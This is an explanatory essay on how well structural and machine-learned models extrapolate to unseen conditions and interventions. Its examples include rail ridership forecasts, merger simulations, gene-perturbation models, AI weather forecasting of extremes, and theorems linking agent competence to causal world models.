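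*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) extends the idea to combinations. It studies when the outcomes of all combinations can be determined from data in which only one factor varies at a time, such as separate trials of two drugs. It too relies on noise that enters before a nonlinear function. For example, if the outcome is g(dose A + dose B + noise), a trial of drug A alone reveals the shape of g, which also applies to the combination.

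### Known physical laws

A physical law can justify a much longer extrapolation, because it specifies the shape of the curve and leaves only a few constants to estimate. If a car brakes with constant force, its braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed. A car that needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h will therefore need 56 metres from 100 km/h. This prediction depends on the braking force being the same at both speeds. On a wet road it may not be, because tyres that grip well at 50 km/h may slide on a film of water at 100 km/h.

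Knowing that a process repeats can help in a similar way. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial that closely approximates it between −π and π but is about 11.9 at 2π, where the sine is 0. Someone who knows that the process repeats can encode a model's inputs to reflect this, which turns a question about 2π into one about 0, where there are data.

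Researchers have also begun to calculate how large errors can be when the training data and the new situations have no overlap. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) does this for physical systems that change abruptly, as a solid does when it melts. Its error bounds depend on the type of function the model can learn and on where the training and test situations lie. They require no measurements from beyond the transition, but they hold only for the types of function they cover. Neural networks failed to extrapolate in the same study.

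### Forecasting the use of a new railway

Social science has few laws as reliable as those of physics, so it matters how well its structural models predict events. An early test was BART, a railway under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Before it opened, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to predict how many people would use it.

Planners at the time mostly used "gravity models", which predict the number of trips between two areas from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden instead modelled the choices of individual travellers. Each way of travelling receives a score V based on features such as its cost, waiting time and distance from home, and the probability that a traveller chooses option i is

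exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j),

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the Gumbel-max model applied to human choices. The railway did not exist yet, but its fares and travel times were predictable. McFadden could therefore add it as a new option and assume that travellers would weigh time against money as they already did when choosing between cars and buses.

As McFadden recounts in Access Magazine, the official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden describes his team's forecast as partly "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, which by itself would have made the BART forecast too high. It also overestimated how many people would still take the bus, which by itself would have made the forecast too low. Because these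 errors offset each other, the accurate total is weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

McFadden's success was unusual. BART's own forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400. An article in Access Magazine (2016) says that few later forecasts for other cities came close to actual ridership, although McFadden's methods were publicly available. A 1989 study by Don Pickrell, cited in Transfers Magazine (2019), found that forecasts for the ten federally funded US rail projects then in operation had overestimated ridership by an average of 65%. These errors are not direct evidence against McFadden's model, because many of the forecasts used other methods and the people who made them may have had reasons to be optimistic.

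### Predicting prices after airline mergers

Competition authorities use structural models to predict whether a merger will raise prices. A standard merger simulation estimates how many customers would switch if one company raised its price, and assumes that each company sets the price that maximises its own profit. It then recalculates prices as if the merging companies had a single owner, holding costs and the way companies compete fixed.

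Suppose that two airlines each sell 300 − 2p + 0.5r seats, where p is the airline's own fare in dollars and r is its rival's, and that each passenger costs $100 to carry. As competitors, both airlines charge about $143. After a merger they charge $150, because the merged company keeps the passengers who switch from one airline to the other. A standard simulation would predict this 5% rise. But if the merger also reduces the cost per passenger to $80, the most profitable fare is $140, which is lower than the fare before the merger.

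In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Peters (2006) used data from before five US airline mergers of the 1980s to predict fares, then compared the predictions with what passengers later paid. The standard method did not generally give accurate forecasts. Peters then added post-merger data to find out why. An earlier version of the paper, which covered six mergers, found that the change of ownership could explain a large part of the price changes, and that changes in costs or in how airlines competed accounted for most of the rest. The published article concludes that Peters's assumption about how airlines compete was an important source of error.

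The simulations therefore failed in much the way the Lucas critique would suggest. They allowed for the new owner's incentive to raise fares but assumed that the airlines would otherwise compete as before. Data from before a merger may not show how competition will change. *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Linder, 2023) describes the accuracy of standard merger simulations as still largely an open question.

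## How accurately do trained models predict interventions and conditions they have not seen?

Peters could test merger simulations against the fares passengers paid after the mergers. Researchers can similarly check models that learn from data without an explicit theory. Biologists can switch off a gene and compare the result with a model's prediction, and meteorologists can compare the forecast of an unprecedented storm with the storm itself. In both fields, the models' accuracy has depended heavily on whether their training data contained similar cases.

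### Switching genes on and off

Biologists measure how active a gene is by counting the RNA molecules copied from it. With a technique called CRISPR, they can raise or suppress a chosen gene's activity, which they call a perturbation, and record how thousands of other genes respond. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes roughly 200 million pairs, too many to test them all.

Several groups have therefore built foundation models of the cell, large neural networks trained on data from millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA.

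Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues first tested the models on data from an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together in human leukaemia cells. They trained the models on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs and measured the error over the 1,000 most active genes.

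They compared the models with a simple additive rule:

predicted activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither.

Suppose a third gene has an activity of 2.0 in undisturbed cells, 2.5 when A is activated and 3.2 when B is. The rule predicts 2.5 + 3.2 − 2.0 = 3.7 for the pair. These activities are logarithms, so adding them means multiplying the quantities of RNA. If A doubles a gene's RNA and B triples it, the rule predicts about six times as much. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the rule, even though it uses no data on pairs.

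A more complex model should have an advantage when two genes interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the models identified these interactions better than a baseline that assumes activating a pair changes nothing. The models mostly predicted that the joint effect would be smaller than the sum. They rarely predicted a larger one, and those predictions were seldom correct.

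In the second test, models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. The simplest guess is the average response to all the training perturbations. No deep-learning model consistently beat either that average or a simple linear model. Only a linear model that had also been trained on perturbations in another cell line consistently beat all the other methods. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only a little, as one would expect from Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing.

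These results come from four datasets, all on cancer cells. One of the foundation models was trained without cancer cells because they have so many mutations.

### Predicting how genes interact

*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) later compared more methods with the additive rule on two datasets. The first comes from the same experiment on leukaemia cells. The table shows how often some of the methods had a smaller error than the rule.

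| Method | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge (a linear regression) | 60 of 75 | 18 of 44 |
| CPA | 11 of 75 | 29 of 44 |
| Transformer | 8 of 75 | 20 of 44 |
| scGPT | 6 of 75 | 13 of 44 |
| GEARS | 0 of 75 | 0 of 44 |

No neural network beat the rule consistently. Gao argues that there was something to learn beyond the rule, since the departures from additivity in the first dataset were about 68% as large as the total effects. Some of these departures may be measurement noise, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could distinguish only about 4% of the possible interactions in this experiment from chance.

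GEARS relies partly on a network that links genes whose activity tends to rise and fall together. When Gao removed the network, the model's average error on the first dataset fell by about a third, though it was still larger than the additive rule's. The links record correlations, and GEARS appears to have used them to predict effects that did not occur.

Gao also looked for a way to tell in advance which predictions would be wrong. Measures of how unfamiliar the inputs are did not help much, because the model had already seen both genes separately and only the combination was new. The gap between the model's prediction and the additive rule's was a better signal. For GEARS, this gap ranked the predictions almost exactly by their error, with a correlation of 0.98. Discarding the half of the predictions with the largest gaps reduced the average error by 38%.

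That correlation is unsurprising, because the additive rule was much closer to the truth than GEARS was, so a GEARS prediction far from the rule's was bound to be far from the truth too. The correlation also became much weaker when Gao scored only the 20 genes that responded most, which are often the ones biologists care about.

### Accuracy falls with distance

For single genes, prediction accuracy depends heavily on how similar a response is to earlier responses. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a widely copied design called STATE in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*. STATE has an encoder, which summarises undisturbed cells, and a decoder, which predicts how they will respond when a gene is suppressed. They combined the same type of decoder with three different encoders and tested each on four cell lines, for twelve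 combinations in total.

In each test, the decoder trained on all the perturbations in three cell lines and some of those in the fourth, then predicted the rest. The training data could therefore include suppression of the same gene in another line, which makes this test easier than predicting the effect of suppressing a gene that was not suppressed in any of the training data.

Accuracy was the correlation, across genes, between predicted and observed changes in activity. A score of 1 means the prediction has exactly the right pattern, and 0 means it is unrelated to the truth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues then measured the cosine distance between each observed response and the most similar response in the training data. This distance is 0 for two responses with the same pattern and 1 for two unrelated ones. They counted a response as far from the training data if the distance was more than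 0.5.

| Prediction method | All test genes | Genes far from training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Decoder with scGPT encoder | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Decoder with SE-600M encoder | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Decoder with Tahoe-x1 encoder | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Linear regression on the decoders' inputs | 0.37–0.40 | 0.14–0.16 |

Over all test genes, the decoders clearly beat a baseline that always predicts the average response. For responses unlike those in training, they scored between 0.07 and 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the baseline, and each decoder did worse than a linear regression on its own inputs. The overall scores therefore depend largely on how many test genes resemble training genes.

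Two genes in liver cells illustrate the difference. *RPL6* encodes part of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins. The training data included other ribosomal genes, whose suppression had similar effects, and the model accurately predicted the response to suppressing *RPL6* with all three encoders. Nothing in the training data resembled the response to suppressing *SNAPC5*, and the model predicted it poorly with all three.

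Zhang, Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the decoder's first layer, which passes on information about the perturbation in at most 32 directions set by the training data, so it loses responses that need other directions. The decoders also did not make full use of the training data. Averaging the five training responses closest to the true one gave correlations about 0.14 higher, although this method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true response.

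### A score for doubtful predictions

The distance that explains the errors can't be measured until someone does the experiment. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore propose measuring the distance from the *predicted* response to the nearest training response. Across the twelve combinations, this distance's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.81 in magnitude, compared with 0.88 for the true distance. The 10% of predictions with the smallest distances were about twice as accurate as average.

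A single cut-off of about 0.10 on the score separated better from worse predictions in all twelve combinations. With every encoder, the prediction for *RPL6* passed this cut-off and the one for *SNAPC5* failed. Cut-offs chosen without one of the cell lines or encoders worked nearly as well on the one left out. This matters because a laboratory with a new cell line rarely has enough measurements to set its own cut-off.

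King and Zeng's distance checks compare a question's inputs with the data, whereas this score is based on the output. This helps when two genes look unrelated but have similar effects. But a model can also get a good score by wrongly predicting a familiar response to an unfamiliar gene.

The score was less reliable when Zhang, Huang and colleagues removed whole families of related genes from the training data of all four cell lines. It still tended to identify the better predictions in nine of the twelve combinations, and the three exceptions all involved the same cell line. A biologist exploring a little-studied group of genes would be in a similar position, and would most need to know which predictions to distrust.

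### Disputes over the metrics

Some researchers think the usual benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, point out that many perturbations have similar effects because they put the cell under stress or stop it dividing. Suppose that suppressing any gene raises the activity of 100 stress-related genes by 2 units, and that the effect specific to each suppressed gene is about 0.5 units. A model that predicts only the shared rise will get a high correlation every time, even though it predicts the same effect for every perturbation.

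Across ten datasets, models scored higher where this shared response was stronger, with a correlation of 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. Viñas Torné and colleagues then measured each response relative to the average perturbed cell instead of an unperturbed one, so that predicting the shared response no longer raised a model's score. Every method then scored poorly on single-gene perturbations that were not in the training data.

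The new measure detected some predictive ability that the old one did not. scGPT scored slightly higher than the other methods, and its predictions contained information about broad effects. For example, given one perturbation that damages chromosomes and one that does not, scGPT would rank them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This might help a biologist decide which genes to study first, even if the predictions for individual genes are poor.

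Metrics can also change which model appears best. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found a problem in how evaluators test whether a predicted change is statistically significant. Many models predict one average response, which the software copies to match the number of real cells. The copies add no information, but the test counts them as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 undisturbed cells, the test statistic becomes about 7.6 times as large. The top-scoring model on Precision, a common metric, changed in 86.7% of comparisons when evaluators counted more genes.

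After allowing for this problem, Panagopoulos and colleagues found that the best of eight methods was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used information from the Gene Ontology, a database of known gene functions. This result doesn't favor the largest neural networks or the simplest linear models.

*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to deep learning. Its Large Perturbation Model consistently beat GEARS, CPA and methods based on scGPT across eight experimental settings, and it improved with more data. The model learns a separate description of each perturbation, type of measurement and biological setting, so it can combine experiments that have little in common. It can predict new combinations of these, but only if each one appears somewhere in its training data. For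 example, it could predict what suppressing a gene does in kidney cells if it had data on that gene in other cells and on other genes in kidney cells, but it could not do so if it had no data on kidney cells.

Panagopoulos and colleagues also included the Large Perturbation Model among the eight methods they compared, and it did not come first. The two results are compatible because their test used genes entirely absent from the training data, a task the model was not designed for.

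A few measurements in a new setting can greatly improve a model's predictions there. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) present a linear model in *How Far Can Linear Go?* that adapts to a new cell line using as few as ten perturbations measured in that line, provided it has data on the other perturbations from other lines. They attribute its success to genes working in groups, so that many perturbations trigger the same few programmes in different kinds of cell.

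Researchers still dispute whether deep-learning models outperform simple baselines. Gao cites a 2025 paper by Henry Miller and colleagues whose title states that these models "do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics". An uninformative baseline is easier to beat than the additive rule, which uses the measured effects of both genes. In their 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues conclude that foundation models cannot always beat simple baselines, even after adaptation to a specific task. They see a continuing need to clarify what such models should be able to do and how to measure it.

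All these tests measure average effects on groups of cells. Inferring the counterfactual for a single cell, meaning what it would have done if it had not been perturbed, requires a further assumption, such as rank preservation. Accurate predictions of averages are therefore not enough to justify individual counterfactuals, although inaccurate ones are a reason to doubt them.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

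Weather forecasts concern individual events. AI weather models learn from a reconstruction of several decades of global weather. They take the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predict its state six or twelve hours later, and then repeat the process from their own prediction. Conventional models instead solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model could forecast storms stronger than any it had seen. They trained the AI model FourCastNet on five versions of the weather from 1979 to 2015:

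- the complete data;
- the data without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- the data without a random quarter of the moments, keeping all the strong cyclones;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific.

Removing the strong cyclones also removed about a quarter of the data, so the random version checked the effect of having less data. Sun and colleagues trained five models on each version and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and in all 20 it fell below 970 hectopascals.

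Models trained on strong cyclones forecast the test storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. Removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference. Models trained without any strong tropical cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When Sun and colleagues started these models from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the models predicted that it would weaken.

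In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the complete data had Lee reaching Category 5, but every forecast from models trained without strong cyclones had it weakening at first, with its central pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for five days. People in its path who relied on these forecasts would have expected a much less dangerous storm. The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because these models were as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones.

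Models trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better than those trained without any strong tropical cyclones. They predicted that all the test storms in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. They had apparently learned from similar storms elsewhere. The data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help, because they get their energy in a different way and the same low pressure goes with different winds. The training data must therefore include events that work in a similar way, not just similar values.

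The AI model GraphCast forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall well, even though it was unprecedented there. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes such successes to similar events in other regions.

### Record temperatures and newer storm models

Sun and colleagues removed storms artificially, but new extremes also occur naturally. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected all the cases in 2018 and 2020 when heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979. For 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so the number of separate events is much smaller.

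One study compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European weather centre. Over all weather in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind, and two of the three did for temperature. But for record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The forecasts seemed to have a soft limit at each location, near the most extreme value in its training data.

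Comparing models only on cases where a record was broken can be unfair, because a model that constantly predicts records will seem better than it is. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues therefore also selected cases in which the forecast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

Newer AI models forecast tropical cyclones well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on general weather data and a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three other AI models on 178 cyclones. The versions in operational use improved on the European centre's physics-based forecasts, and the improvement was larger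 near cyclones than worldwide.

These results are consistent with those of Sun and colleagues, whose models also did fairly well when their training data included strong cyclones. The results show that AI models can forecast dangerous storms very well when trained on enough of them, but they do not show how the models would handle a storm far stronger than any on record.

### How hot would the heatwave have been without global warming?

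Whether climate change made a particular heatwave worse is a true counterfactual question. The *storyline* method is one way to answer it. It keeps the pattern of winds and pressure systems much as it was and changes the background climate.

*Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* uses a physics-based model to estimate how the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America would have differed in another climate. The researchers changed the starting conditions of real forecasts to represent a cooler pre-industrial world or a warmer future one, then ran the forecasts again. The procedure resembles abduction, action and prediction, with the weather observed just before the heatwave providing the details specific to that event.

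Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and colleagues (2024), in *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events*, used a newer version of FourCastNet, which takes minutes on an ordinary computer. They estimated the effect of global warming by comparing the climates of 1850–1900 and 1980–2014 in ten physics-based climate models. Then they subtracted this effect from the observed weather one to five days before an event, and compared the forecast from these adjusted conditions with the forecast from the observed ones.

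For a heatwave in Spain and Portugal in August 2018, the forecast was about 1.5°C hotter with today's climate than without warming, which agrees well with an earlier study made after the event. For Hurricane Florence in 2018, warming lowered the pressure at the centre by about 2 to 3 hectopascals and strengthened the winds around it by 2 to 4 metres per second. For Storm Ciarán in 2023, the estimated change in pressure was about 1 hectopascal and was not statistically significant. A second AI model, Pangu-Weather, gave comparable results with some differences.

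The forecasts of what actually happened had errors of similar size or larger. The model made the Iberian heatwave about 1°C too cool and Florence's pressure about 10 to 20 hectopascals too high. Such errors would cancel out if they were the same in both forecasts, but the tests on record temperatures suggest that AI models underestimate heat more as it becomes more extreme. If the model was 1.0°C too cool in today's climate and only 0.6°C too cool without warming, the true effect of warming would be 1.9°C instead of 1.5°C. Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues say the effect of such errors on attribution needs more research.

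Comparing an AI model with a physics-based one can reveal what the AI model leaves out. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves*, compared the AI-based model NeuralGCM with a physics-based climate model on the 2021 heatwave and on versions of it in a warmer future. NeuralGCM reproduced the actual heatwave accurately and gave realistic projections for the middle of the century. However, it lacks feedbacks from the land. Soil can dry out during a heatwave, which makes the air hotter because less water evaporates to cool it. NeuralGCM's accuracy on the 2021 heatwave therefore did not show that it included every process relevant to a heatwave in a warmer climate.

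Predictions can also be checked against physical laws. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so a storm in a warmer climate should usually bring more rain. Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and García-Herrera (2026), in *Forecast-based Attribution of Climate Change Signals in High-Impact Extratropical Cyclones*, found increases close to this rate across the regions affected by two storms, with larger ones in some places. Another check is to test the method inside a simulation. Loer (2026), in *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, trained neural networks on climate-model simulations to predict European temperatures from the atmospheric circulation and the level of global warming, then compared the predictions with simulations of the counterfactual climate.

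An AI forecast's agreement with physics-based models is only partly independent evidence. In the study of the Iberian heatwave, the estimate of how much the climate has warmed came from physics-based models, so an error in that estimate would affect the AI forecast too.

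## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the mechanisms?

A model can predict familiar events accurately without including every mechanism behind them, as NeuralGCM does. If a model still performs well after those mechanisms change in many different ways, that is much stronger evidence that it has learned them, and under certain assumptions it is proof.

### Agents that cope with many changes

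Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent (a system that chooses actions to achieve an objective) must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it chooses well after each of a wide range of changes to that environment. An observer who knows the objective could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a garden path is wet. The path is wet 80% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. An observer who doesn't know these figures can find them as follows:

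1. The observer tells the agent that someone has turned the sprinkler on. The agent predicts "wet".
2. The observer then describes a gamble. With probability q someone turned the sprinkler on, and otherwise someone dried the path. The chance of a wet path is now 0.8q.
3. The observer lowers q until the agent switches to "dry". An optimal agent switches at q = 62.5%, where the chance of a wet path is exactly 1/2. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives 80%.

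A similar gamble with the sprinkler off gives 10%. Because the two figures differ, the sprinkler must affect the path. The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the agent's score and works back through their causes. If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, the errors in the reconstructed model are roughly proportional to the shortfall, though the model may miss weak causal links.

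The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable that influences its score, including variables it can't observe, and with random mixtures of such changes. It must know what has changed, and the best choice must depend on how the environment works. Its choices must also leave the environment unaffected, which holds for prediction but not for driving. Richens and Everitt expected to drop this condition. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning even when choices affect the environment.

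The theorem also does not imply that there is a training method that will produce such an agent. If the training data show only that two variables are correlated, no method can learn to handle changes to both without further assumptions.

The reconstructed model gives the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals about single cases. If someone turned the sprinkler on and the path was wet, rain might have wet it anyway. Tian and Pearl's formulas put the probability that the path would have been dry with the sprinkler off between 87.5% and 100%, and even a perfect agent's choices would not narrow that range. The theorem also concerns only the information in the agent's choices, so an enormous table listing the best choice after every possible change would meet its conditions.

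### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that pursues many goals in one environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal can have several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The paper proves that if an agent is competent at enough goals with many steps, an observer can recover the probabilities of moving between states from the agent's choices.

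The proof again looks for the point at which the agent switches. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of its attempts to open a door. The observer asks it to make 100 attempts and lets it choose whether to aim for more than r successes or at most r. An optimal robot chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 70, the median number of successes. The observer can therefore infer from the switch that the probability of success is about 70%.

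If P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and the agent achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as an optimal agent would, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The error can be small even for an agent that often fails, if the goals are long enough. An agent with only a tenth of the optimal success rate must still encode P to within about 0.02 if it maintains that rate on goals with 10,001 steps.

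The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001 and the other values are as in the first calculation, the error could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent whose goal depends only on the next step may not need any of the probabilities, because it can choose the action most likely to work without estimating how likely that is.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable ones.

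Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent may know the probability that each of its actions will be followed by a low barometer reading and rain, but not whether the barometer affects the rain. It could still plan well, but it could not predict what would happen if someone else moved the needle.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Neither theorem covers a model that has only learned to predict ordinary data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model on planetary orbits. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems that cannot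 be solved with Kepler's ellipses.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact). They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and tested its predictions of the force elsewhere. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the strength of the force can't be determined from the planet's positions alone. In their larger test, they therefore gave the model two true values from each test system, after which only the distance varied.

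The force predictions were still poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions. The five formulas were all different, and three appear below.

| | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

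Two of these formulas do not include the distance. The transformer may not have calculated any of them, since a formula search will return something odd when the predictions follow no simple rule. But the same search found Newton's law in every sample when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself did not cause the failure.

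Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on game records chose legal moves about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the models often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. They had learned enough about the board to choose legal moves, but not necessarily enough for a different task.

### Can small changes in training fix the problem?

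*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure partly to how it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. The trained model had only partly learned which intervals were close together, and without accurate distances it could not calculate the force.

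Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The resulting transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal values that corresponded to Newton's force. Recent positions are enough because, over a short time step,

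next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The two models would predict different paths if a collision knocked a planet off course. A model that extends an ellipse through all the earlier positions would at first keep predicting the old orbit. One that calculates the acceleration from the latest positions could predict the new orbit almost immediately.

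These results show that transformers can avoid the original failure. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law they were looking for, and limiting the model to recent positions hinted at the law's form. Researchers studying an unknown mechanism would have no comparable way to tell which version of the model was right. The sun's mass was also the same in all of the simplified orbits, so those data could not show how the force depends on it.

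*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports another success with a model trained on simulated positions and velocities. The model's internal frequencies matched Kepler's rule that a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to a^(−3/2), where a is half the long axis of the elliptical orbit. The fitted exponent was −1.4991. Kepler's rule is a real regularity of the orbits, but it is not the law of force that produces them.

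### Taxi routes and the map behind them

An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), raised the same question by training transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models were good at planning routes. But a street map reconstructed from their outputs looked little like Manhattan, and their performance broke down when they had to take detours.

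Later work questions how much of this failure came from an incorrect map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers with 48 layers perform much better than those with 12. It also avoids test routes that require longer planning than the training routes did, because a planning failure could be mistaken for an error in the map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that a map reconstructed from outputs cannot show whether the model's internal map is wrong or whether the model fails to track its position on a correct one. That distinction matters for repairing the model, but in either case its directions fail when a passenger needs a detour.

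Low prediction error is also a poor guide to how well a model supports planning. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. For most models, planning success dropped sharply after even mild changes to the images.

### Where the results conflict

These failures are consistent with the theorems, which apply to agents that are already competent across many changes or goals. The orbit model had learned one prediction task, and the taxi models could not handle detours. Together, the results suggest that researchers should test a model on changes like those they want to ask about. Success on some of these changes is only partial evidence about the rest, because the theorems require competence across the whole range.

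Findings about Othello models conflict more directly. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who changed the board position represented inside a transformer and found that its predicted moves changed to match. This worked even for positions outside the training data, which suggests that the model used its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Yet Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models made little use of the board when learning new tasks. Both findings could be correct, since a model may use information for the task it was trained on and ignore it when learning another. But they support different answers to the question of whether such a model "has" a world model.

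### Predicting what an AI system will do

The same problem arises when the unknown mechanism is inside an AI system. Developers who have seen its decisions in one setting may want to know what it would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far the observed decisions determine the answer. They assume that the system chooses whatever its internal causal model predicts will work best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the observed setting.

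In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type directly.

| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | fails | works |
| 2 | abnormal | fails | works |
| 3 | abnormal | works | fails |
| 4 | normal | works | works |
| 5 | abnormal | fails | fails |

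Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. Suppose a hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure normal. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both agree with the table but predict different results for these patients:

| | A works for | B works for | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal model | 20% | 80% | B |
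| Second internal model | 80% | 40% | A |

Nothing in the AI's past behaviour shows which model it has. The observations limit the possibilities, because 40% of patients had normal blood pressure anyway, and B works for all of them and A for half. Nobody has seen how either treatment works for the other 60% once their blood pressure is normal. B's success rate with the second drug could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and A's from 20% to 80%. In the AI's internal model, B could be anywhere from 80 percentage points better than A to 40 points worse.

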